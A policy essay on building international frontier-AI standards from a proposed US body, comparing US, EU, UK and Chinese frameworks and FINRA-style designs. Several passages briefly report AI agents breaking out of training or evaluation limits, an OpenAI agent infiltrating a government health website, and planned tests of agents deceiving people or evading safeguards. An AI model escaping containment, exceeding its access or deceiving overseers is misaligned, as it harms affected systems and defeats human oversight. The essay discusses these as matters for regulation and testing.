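# Building International Standards for Frontier AI from a National Framework

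## What standards are and how a national one can become international

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Hassabis is co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models the body would test. He wrote that the US effort would "provide a strong starting point for creating shared international standards on Frontier AI". Getting other countries to use a national standard is a separate job from writing a good one, and he said much less about how that would happen.

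A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, but people use them almost everywhere. A country with no developer of its own has little say over how a model is made, yet someone could use that model to attack its hospitals and banks. Other countries' laws can also affect its people, which Roberts and Ziosi call a policy externality in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on interviews with 50 standards experts.

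Roberts and Ziosi expect that AI safety standards will need pressure from regulators, customers or concern for reputation to spread, because the technology itself doesn't require a common standard. Railways have a strong reason to agree on a gauge, since a train cannot run on track of two different widths, but two AI models can differ in every respect and both still work. In ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, Nicole Kobie asked what would lead a Chinese company to comply. The only incentive she found in the proposal was that a model would eventually have to pass the US assessment before its developer could deploy it in the US market. She noted that China had instead called for a global AI organisation open to all countries.

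### From a written requirement to a legal duty

The vocabulary of standards comes mostly from trade in goods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations. Conformity assessment means showing that a product meets a standard or regulation, by testing, inspection, audit or certification.

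Suppose a US body wants to stop frontier models from helping people make biological weapons. "A model shall not help" is no use as a standard, because nobody can test it. The drafters could write a design standard, which prescribes the method, such as leaving certain virology papers out of the training data. Or they could write a performance standard, which sets the result and leaves the method to the developer. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explains the difference with a water pipe. A design standard prescribes copper of a given thickness, while a performance standard prescribes the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it. The primer favours performance standards where possible, because they leave room for new designs.

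The performance version might have two groups of novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a pathogen, one group with the model and the other with only a web search. The model passes if the group using it succeeds no more than five percentage points more often. The standard also has to cover everything that matters for its purpose. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard for a coffee pot's cord alone does not make the pot electrically safe if the heating element can still fail. Testing the model only through its public chat window would be the same mistake when customers can also train it further on their own data.

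A laboratory then runs the trial and reports, say, a difference of three points. Someone still has to review that evidence and issue a statement that the model meets the requirement. If the developer issues the statement, it is a supplier's declaration of conformity; if an independent body does, it is a certificate. (ISO writes standards but issues no certificates, according to ISO's *Conformity assessment*.) Carnahan and Phelps describe declarations as suited to products whose failure would do little harm, or that authorities can penalise or pull from the market. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do severe harm. And if the developer has released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can recall the copies. So the case for an independent certificate looks strong here.

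Certificates also go out of date. The usual remedy is surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks after the product is on sale. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed worried that language models change so often that a certificate could soon lose its value. They thought it might make more sense to certify the organisation than the model.

Laboratories and certifiers also need to be checked, and this is done through accreditation, a formal finding that they are competent. An accreditation body assesses a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for laboratories. Accreditation matters most across borders, because a regulator in Seoul cannot watch a trial in Maryland but can ask whether a body it trusts has assessed the people running it.

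So far the developer has no legal duty to do any of this. A law can create one by naming the standard, which may then become a technical regulation, according to *Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) in the WTO*, from Australia's foreign affairs department (DFAT). The European Union uses a softer method for its AI Act. A company that follows the designated European standards gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities initially assume it complies with the law, but it may try to prove compliance another way. Hassabis proposed a voluntary phase, after which passing the assessment would become a condition of access to the US market.

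Trade law gives other countries a reason to adopt an international standard. WTO members writing a technical regulation are supposed to base it on the relevant international standard unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose, as the US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains. If the imaginary weapons test became an ISO standard, a government that wanted to require a different test would need a reason.

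This pull is weaker for frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi note that the exceptions are broad and that countries diverge in practice. The WTO agreement also excludes services, and most customers reach a frontier model over the internet, which looks more like buying a service than a product. Under the agreement, a standards body is international only if it is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, including China. A body open to only some of them is regional. In his essay, Hassabis looks to a consensus of the "international community", but at a G7 meeting he spoke of a US-led body working with the "international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*. A club of democracies could have great influence, but its standards would probably not count as international under the WTO's definition.

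### Three kinds of "national standards body"

People use the term "standards body" for organisations with very different powers, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about whether a US body could set the world's rules.

In the standards profession, a national standards body is the formal standards body that represents its country at ISO and the IEC. McGarr uses the term this way in *National Standards Bodies in the global AI landscape*, which surveys countries' work on AI standards. Britain's is BSI, the British Standards Institution. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding* with BSI (2024) recognises it as the country's member of ISO, the IEC and their European counterparts, and as the sole producer of British Standards. The memorandum is not legally binding, and BSI acknowledges that no statute underpins its status. The American equivalent, ANSI (the American National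 Standards Institute), approves standards that other organisations write. Those organisations may submit their work to ANSI for approval as an American National Standard or stay outside its process, as StandardsPortal explains.

As members of international standards bodies, BSI and ANSI can propose a national text as the basis for an international standard and then vote on it, with one vote per country. Neither can compel a company to do anything, at home or abroad. The process is also slow. According to Roberts and Ziosi, ISO standards take 18 to 36 months.

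A government AI institute is a technical body that tests advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the US has the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. Roberts and Ziosi found that such institutes' guidance and benchmarks often function much like standards, though they don't go through the formal consensus procedure. The institutes work faster than ISO and more closely with developers. Outside its own country, an institute has to rely on persuasion. It can publish a method, run joint tests with a foreign counterpart, or examine a foreign model if the developer agrees or the weights are public. It cannot order a foreign company to hand over a model, and other governments can decide how much weight to give its findings. Roberts and Ziosi also thought the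 institutes' links with the formal standards bodies looked weak, which is a problem if the institutes are supposed to supply those bodies with tests.

Hassabis instead wants a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). FINRA is private and funded by the brokerage firms it oversees, but it answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. It writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). BSI has none of these enforcement powers.

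FINRA's authority comes from US law and reaches a foreign firm only when the firm wants to do business in the United States. An AI body built the same way would have power over anyone who wanted American customers, but it would have no vote at ISO. To turn its tests into an international standard, it would need to work through ANSI, persuade foreign governments to copy them, or get the US government to negotiate on its behalf. Timing is also a problem. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body operating before the end of 2026, and he wants it to revise its tests perhaps every quarter, so a test could be several versions out of date by the time ISO approved it.

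### Same rules, different rules, accepted results

Countries can cooperate without all adopting one text. Harmonisation means that they use the same rules. Without it, a manufacturer may have to meet different requirements in different countries. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, toys for children under three must withstand a compression force of 110 newtons in the European Union, 114 in Australia and Japan, and either 89 or 111.3 in the United States, depending on the child's age. Canada requires no such test. An AI developer would face the same problem if one country set the pass mark in the weapons trial at five percentage points and another at two.

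Equivalence means that each country keeps its own rules and accepts that the other's achieve the same result. The OECD gives the example of organic food, where two governments can regulate farming differently and still let each other's produce carry the organic label. Such agreements are easier to reach in well-defined areas and between countries that regulate similarly. For frontier AI, one government might require the trial with novices while another relied on experts trying to break the model's safeguards. The two would have to agree that both methods gave the same protection, which would be hard to show at present.

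Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's testing but keep their own rules. For example, a trade agreement between Canada and the European Union lets a European certifier certify a toy to Canadian rules, and a Canadian certifier certify one to European rules. Some writers also use "mutual recognition" for what the OECD calls equivalence, so the term alone does not establish what an agreement covers. Recognition can also be one-way. The OECD's *Best Practice Principles on International Regulatory Co-operation* describes how unilaterally accepting foreign requirements helped countries get medical products and protective equipment during the COVID-19 crisis, and suggests this approach where a country lacks the expertise to develop its own requirements.

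The OECD expresses the trade-off in accepting foreign test results as W = T − pD, where W is the net gain, T is the saving from not repeating the tests, p is the added chance of a wrong certificate, and D is the damage if a product that should have failed gets through. In an invented example, recognition saves $10 million in repeated testing and a failure would cost $100 billion, so recognition brings a net gain only if the added chance of error is below one in 10,000. Governments can be relaxed about accepting foreign results for most toys, because D is small, but not for the weapons test, where D is much larger.

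That argument assumes, though, that the importing country could run the test about as well itself, and many countries have no laboratory able to do it. For them, a competent foreign result may well be more reliable than a domestic one, in which case p is negative and accepting the foreign result is safer.

The same OECD analysis offers some support for Hassabis's "starting point". Governments find it easier to align new rules than old ones because they have less to undo, and when two markets differ in size, the smaller country usually adjusts more. An early US framework could benefit from both its timing and the size of the US market. Market size would help much less with China or the European Union, whose own markets are also large.

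Turning the proposal into a shared standard takes five steps, and failure at one can waste the work on the others. First, someone has to design a national body whose assessments other countries have reason to trust. That body then has to write tests that laboratories abroad can repeat with the same results. Governments and companies have to choose a forum for turning the tests into an international text, whether ISO, a new organisation or a smaller group of states. Countries then have to decide whose test results they will accept. Finally, laws, contracts or market access conditions have to make the standard binding, including on developers who would rather not take part.

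## The national frameworks that could serve as the starting point

By December 2026 the United States had not set up the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July. It had a voluntary testing scheme with secret criteria, a one-page agreement between the White House and six companies, a planned private standards body, and safety laws in three states. The European Union already had binding duties for frontier developers. Britain had a government institute with plenty of testing experience but no power to compel anyone, and China had binding rules that mainly cover the content chatbots produce for the public.

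### The June order

The federal scheme grew out of Anthropic's preview of a model called Mythos in spring 2026, when officials realised that people could use it to launch cyberattacks, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. White House staff drafted an order for an extended government review of new models. President Trump dropped it in May after a last-minute call with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises him on technology, but signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

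Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies use classified benchmarks to assess models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model counts. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Public release may come later still. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as the basis for a mandatory licence.

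A foreign government would find little here to copy. It cannot rerun a classified benchmark or check where the NSA drew the line. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so a test for help with biological weapons would need a different legal home. Even the unclassified parts were hard to see. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework that the agencies had designed under the order. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) they accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

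The government has intervened more forcefully than the order suggests. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive for the safety issues that officials had identified. By August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* described the administration as regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. The government has probably used more power over frontier developers than any other, but it has not published a standard for these interventions that anyone else could adopt.

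Some federal technical work is public. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of the limits set for them during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover everything from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting, and include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. They build on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents. A foreign institute could adopt a document like this immediately because it doesn't depend on a secret threshold.

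### The regulator that stalled and the accord that followed

For a few weeks in the summer, something close to Hassabis's proposal looked likely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as FINRA does. Eastland and Cook wrote that Altman of OpenAI, Nadella of Microsoft and Musk of SpaceX had all praised Hassabis's similar ideas. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft executive order circulated inside the administration.

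Then Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk, who had evidently cooled on the idea, each told Trump they opposed it. They worried about who would run the body and that it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, people familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times. Trump did not agree to set it up. The objection deserves serious attention, and it matters abroad too. If Meta suspects that its American rivals would write the tests to suit themselves, a Chinese or French developer has at least as much reason to suspect the same.

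What Trump did sign, on 29 September, was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The other signatories were executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They committed their companies to four layers of control, which Business Standard sets out in some detail:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
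- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and sees that problems are fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It doesn't name a common auditor or test method. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the Accord says that turning the commitments into law might make sense "over time".

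The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

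Because the standards are internal, six companies could meet the January deadline with six different sets of standards, and six auditors could then confirm that each company follows its own. That would be better than companies assessing themselves, but it would not produce a shared standard, even within the United States. The signatories did promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that doing so may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

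### The companies' own standards body

Three of the six signatories want to go further. On 15 September, OpenAI said the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they meant to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but changed course when the draft order stalled.

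李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the Authority. The Authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The White House had told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a consensus within the industry before the government intervened further.

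Certifying auditors could be the most useful of these jobs, because under the Accord each company hires an auditor and nobody judges whether that auditor is competent. But the hiring deadline is the end of December, so the first auditors will probably start work before the Authority has criteria for judging them.

In September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, how it would divide the work with CAISI, or what it could do to a member that broke the rules. Industry insiders doubt that CAISI has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Authority would write its own benchmarks for deciding which models to assess, and the planners expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round. 李 writes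 that some people in the industry told The Information's reporters that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Zuckerberg rejects the approach and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

A body like this could move faster than any government. But it would be an odd partner for other countries, because no public authority would endorse its findings and three companies with a direct interest in the outcome would have designed it.

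### State laws

The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

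New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains similar duties and shortens the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours. Illinois went further and required safety audits, Crowell & Moring report, and in autumn 2026 California passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. California and the Standards Authority may therefore decide who counts as a qualified auditor at the same time, and they may not agree.

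ARI calls the state laws requiring published frameworks necessary first steps, but objects that they do not guarantee an adequate framework, because a developer can comply by setting itself weak standards and meeting them. ARI wants Congress to have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework. It would keep the same computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations at first, but warns that computation will become a less reliable guide to capability as training becomes more efficient. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, so federal policy could change quickly.

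### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many of the same issues in a single law. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document it and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model should not be classified that way.

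Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. These duties apply to any such model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

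A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail and gives developers one way to show that they comply. The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. In most cases it must also bring in independent outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the EU AI Act still binds it.

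The Commission alone enforces these duties, through the AI Office, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

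The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, caused some confusion because it delayed only some of the Act's duties. It postponed those for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

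ARI's complaint about the state laws also partly applies to the EU, because the developer proposes its own acceptable level of risk. The difference is that the Commission can judge that level inadequate and act on its judgment. But it has held that power for only four months, too short a time to tell how it will use it.

### Britain, and Australia's plans

Britain, by contrast, has built up technical skill without legal powers. On 12 October the AI Security Institute set out how it will work with industry and others on technical practices for frontier developers. According to the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AI progress has outpaced several of the practices that companies use to manage risk, and risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. The institute hopes to help establish best practice that "could later inform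 formal technical standards", and does not seek to impose requirements.

This order makes sense because a formal standard written before anyone knows which practices work would be hard to undo. The institute can also build on earlier work, such as its 2026 joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI reported that the model trailed the leading closed US models.

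The institute's weak point is its access to models, which it tests before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. Reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A letter the institute published that month confirmed that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

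The UK government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the identification, reporting and review of serious AI incidents, including near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Australia plans to go much further. On 10 November, it announced mandatory rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, the same day it released a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the planned duties, which include security controls, published safety frameworks, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports, with a new regulator to enforce them. Australia has not yet published a draft law, a threshold or a start date.

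### China

China regulated generative AI before the EU did. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have been in force since 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so research and internal use are exempt as long as the public has no access. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a public chatbot needs to register before launch.

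A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When the provider tests the model on a sample of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The standard is formally only recommended, but a provider that wants to register has good reason to follow it.

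This standard is ahead of the Western frameworks in one respect, because it is a performance standard with a published pass mark. But its 31 listed risks are mostly about content, starting with violations of "core socialist values", then discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, in its second version since September 2025, covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to monitoring AI risks, but neither it nor the framework sets a pass mark for dangerous capabilities.

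The Measures apply to foreign developers that serve the mainland public, and the Cyberspace Administration can have their services blocked if they break the rules.

### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Legal force | Who tests | What it covers | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Federal agencies; the NSA sets the threshold | Cyber capabilities | Only those that volunteer |
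| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company, then an auditor it hires | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended access to systems | None so far; all six companies are American |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Private, with no stated enforcement powers | Undecided | Models above a threshold it would set | Undecided |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding | The developer, with audits in Illinois | Catastrophic risks and safety incidents | Developers whose business brings them under state law |
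| EU AI Act | Binding; fines up to 3% of turnover | The developer and outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Any developer that puts a model on the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | The institute | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and model behaviour | By agreement with the developer |
| China's Interim Measures | Binding | The provider, before registration | Public generative AI services, mainly their content | Any service offered to the mainland public |

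### Starting from Washington or from Brussels

The argument for starting from the United States is mostly about access. Most frontier developers are there, and so are the people who know how the models work. Testing requires access to a model, and the British episode in September suggests that Washington can decide whether anyone abroad gets it. The Commission has a legal right to demand access to a model on the EU market, but a developer can keep its most capable model off that market or use it only internally. ARI argues that models in internal use can reach dangerous thresholds before release, and the UK institute likewise places some of the risk in development. The government of the country where the model is developed is best placed to inspect it at that stage.

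This is a good argument for involving the United States, but a weaker one for adopting its framework. Much of the expertise belongs to the companies, and insiders doubt whether CAISI has enough of its own. US policy has also been unstable. Between May and September 2026, the administration scrapped one order, signed a weaker one, considered creating a regulator but did not, and settled on a voluntary accord. A foreign government trying to align its rules with Washington's would have had to start again several times.

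The EU's duties, by contrast, are public, already law, and apply to American companies. Three of the leading US developers have signed the full code that explains how to meet them, so a country that copied those duties would be asking these companies for work they already do for the EU. Australia's planned rules look much more like the EU's than like anything the US federal government has adopted.

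However, neither the Act nor the code contains a test that a laboratory in another country could run as written. They require state-of-the-art evaluation but leave most of the choice of method to the developer and its evaluators. A government could take its list of duties from the EU in 2027, but it would probably have to get the tests from CAISI, the British institute and the companies.

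## Designing a national body that other countries can rely on

If the body that Hassabis proposed passed a new model for release, a government in a country with no frontier developer would have to decide how far to trust that result. That government would not have appointed the testers, the companies under test might be paying the testers' salaries, and the White House might have the power to change the result. Companies and scholars published several designs for a US body in 2026. The designs handle these problems very differently, and most were written for American readers.

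### How FINRA works

FINRA's power rests on compulsory membership. A brokerage firm must join to trade securities in the United States, and no rival body exists, as Thomas explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). FINRA regulates more than 3,300 firms, according to *Securities Regulation* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Their fees supply most of its budget of roughly $1.5 billion, according to PIABA's *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing*.

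FINRA writes the rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve any substantial change, and FINRA says this can generally take up to 240 days. Minor changes take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA also inspects its members, investigates suspected violations, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

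Hassabis wants new tests perhaps every quarter, but the slower rule-making track takes 240 days. Thomas would therefore put benchmark updates on the fast track, where they apply immediately unless the supervising agency suspends them.

FINRA's board has a chief executive, ten governors from industry and a slightly larger number of public governors, who must have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Thomas counts 12 public governors, while FINRA lists 11 on its website. The number can change because the board can have 22 to 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

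FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 deserved the label. In favour of self-regulation, Thomas points out that the SEC has repeatedly compared it with the alternatives and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. But the SEC helped build the system, so it isn't a neutral judge.

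### The competing designs

In Hassabis's plan, a model is "Frontier-class" if it reaches certain scores on benchmarks that the body chooses and keeps updating. The developer would share the model for review up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary until the assessment had proved "effective and robust", after which a model would have to pass to enter the US market. The tests would cover cyber and biological threats, and whether an AI agent tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards. The body would write the first tests in consultation with the companies, but later it should have its own secret tests, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier companies.

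He does not say who would decide that the assessment was robust enough, or by when. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but that there must be a clear roadmap to a mandatory one. Other governments need that roadmap too, because they can't plan around a requirement that might never take effect.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published about three weeks before Hassabis's essay, proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed it, using a standard set of documents such as the technical summaries that companies publish with their models. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once the FARO had adopted standards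 for them. In the early years, then, a foreign government could learn from an audit whether a company had followed its own framework, but very little about what the model could do.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent and, once it has enough staff and equipment, require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and how it responded to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model anyway.

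*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would require a government agency or a licensed private evaluator to test frontier models. The government could stop or reverse the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with an unsafe plane. The company's detailed framework (Anthropic, 2026) is more tentative. It would require independent evaluation within six months of a law passing, but it presents the power to block models as a set of options and accepts that governments might begin with something lighter.

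Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, filled in many of the details that Hassabis left out. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make membership mandatory and build a supervising agency around CAISI's testing staff. Models would have to pass safety evaluations even if the developer used them only internally.

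| Design | Models or developers covered | Who pays | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Models above set benchmark scores | Mostly industry | A board including independent experts and open-source representatives, under federal oversight |
| Google | 10²⁶ operations at first, then a test of capability | Industry | A board of independent directors and industry representatives; a federal agency can veto |
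| OpenAI | The most capable models, with no figure given | Congress | CAISI's director, reporting to a cabinet member |
| Anthropic | Developers using over 10²⁵ operations, with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Government funding or an industry pool for evaluators | A government agency, with licensed evaluators as one option |
| Thomas | 10²⁶ operations at first, then a test of capability | A charge on computing power | A board with an independent majority, under a supervising agency |

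### Who pays

Industry funding is attractive because good testers are expensive. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so a hundred would cost $100 million a year before any spending on computing. Congress rarely allows civil servants to earn that much. Google argues for market-rate salaries for the same reason.

Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings. A company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, a practice that badly damaged public trust in ratings in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is imperfect because a bond issuer could take its business to a more generous agency, whereas a developer facing a single compulsory body could not. It fits much better where developers choose their own auditors, as they do under the White House Accord. Anthropic's framework treats this "evaluator shopping" as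 a real danger and suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

A single body has a different problem, which is that it would have very few members, perhaps a dozen by Thomas's estimate. A threat by one of its 3,300 firms to withhold fees would hardly affect FINRA, but a body funded equally by four AI companies would depend on each for a quarter of its budget. Thomas would therefore charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, making the body less dependent on any one developer. The law would set a minimum and a maximum for its funding, so that nobody could underfund it or let it grow without limit. Under the same plan, however, a French company that rented American servers would help pay for a body in which it had no vote.

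Nguyen and colleagues would go further and split the work into three parts, each with its own organisations and funding. One group would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", without money from any AI company. Industry could fund the second part, shared testing tools, through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the third part, the evaluations. For these, Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the security expertise of a research organisation like RAND with the civil-rights expertise of a nonprofit like the Center for Democracy & Technology.

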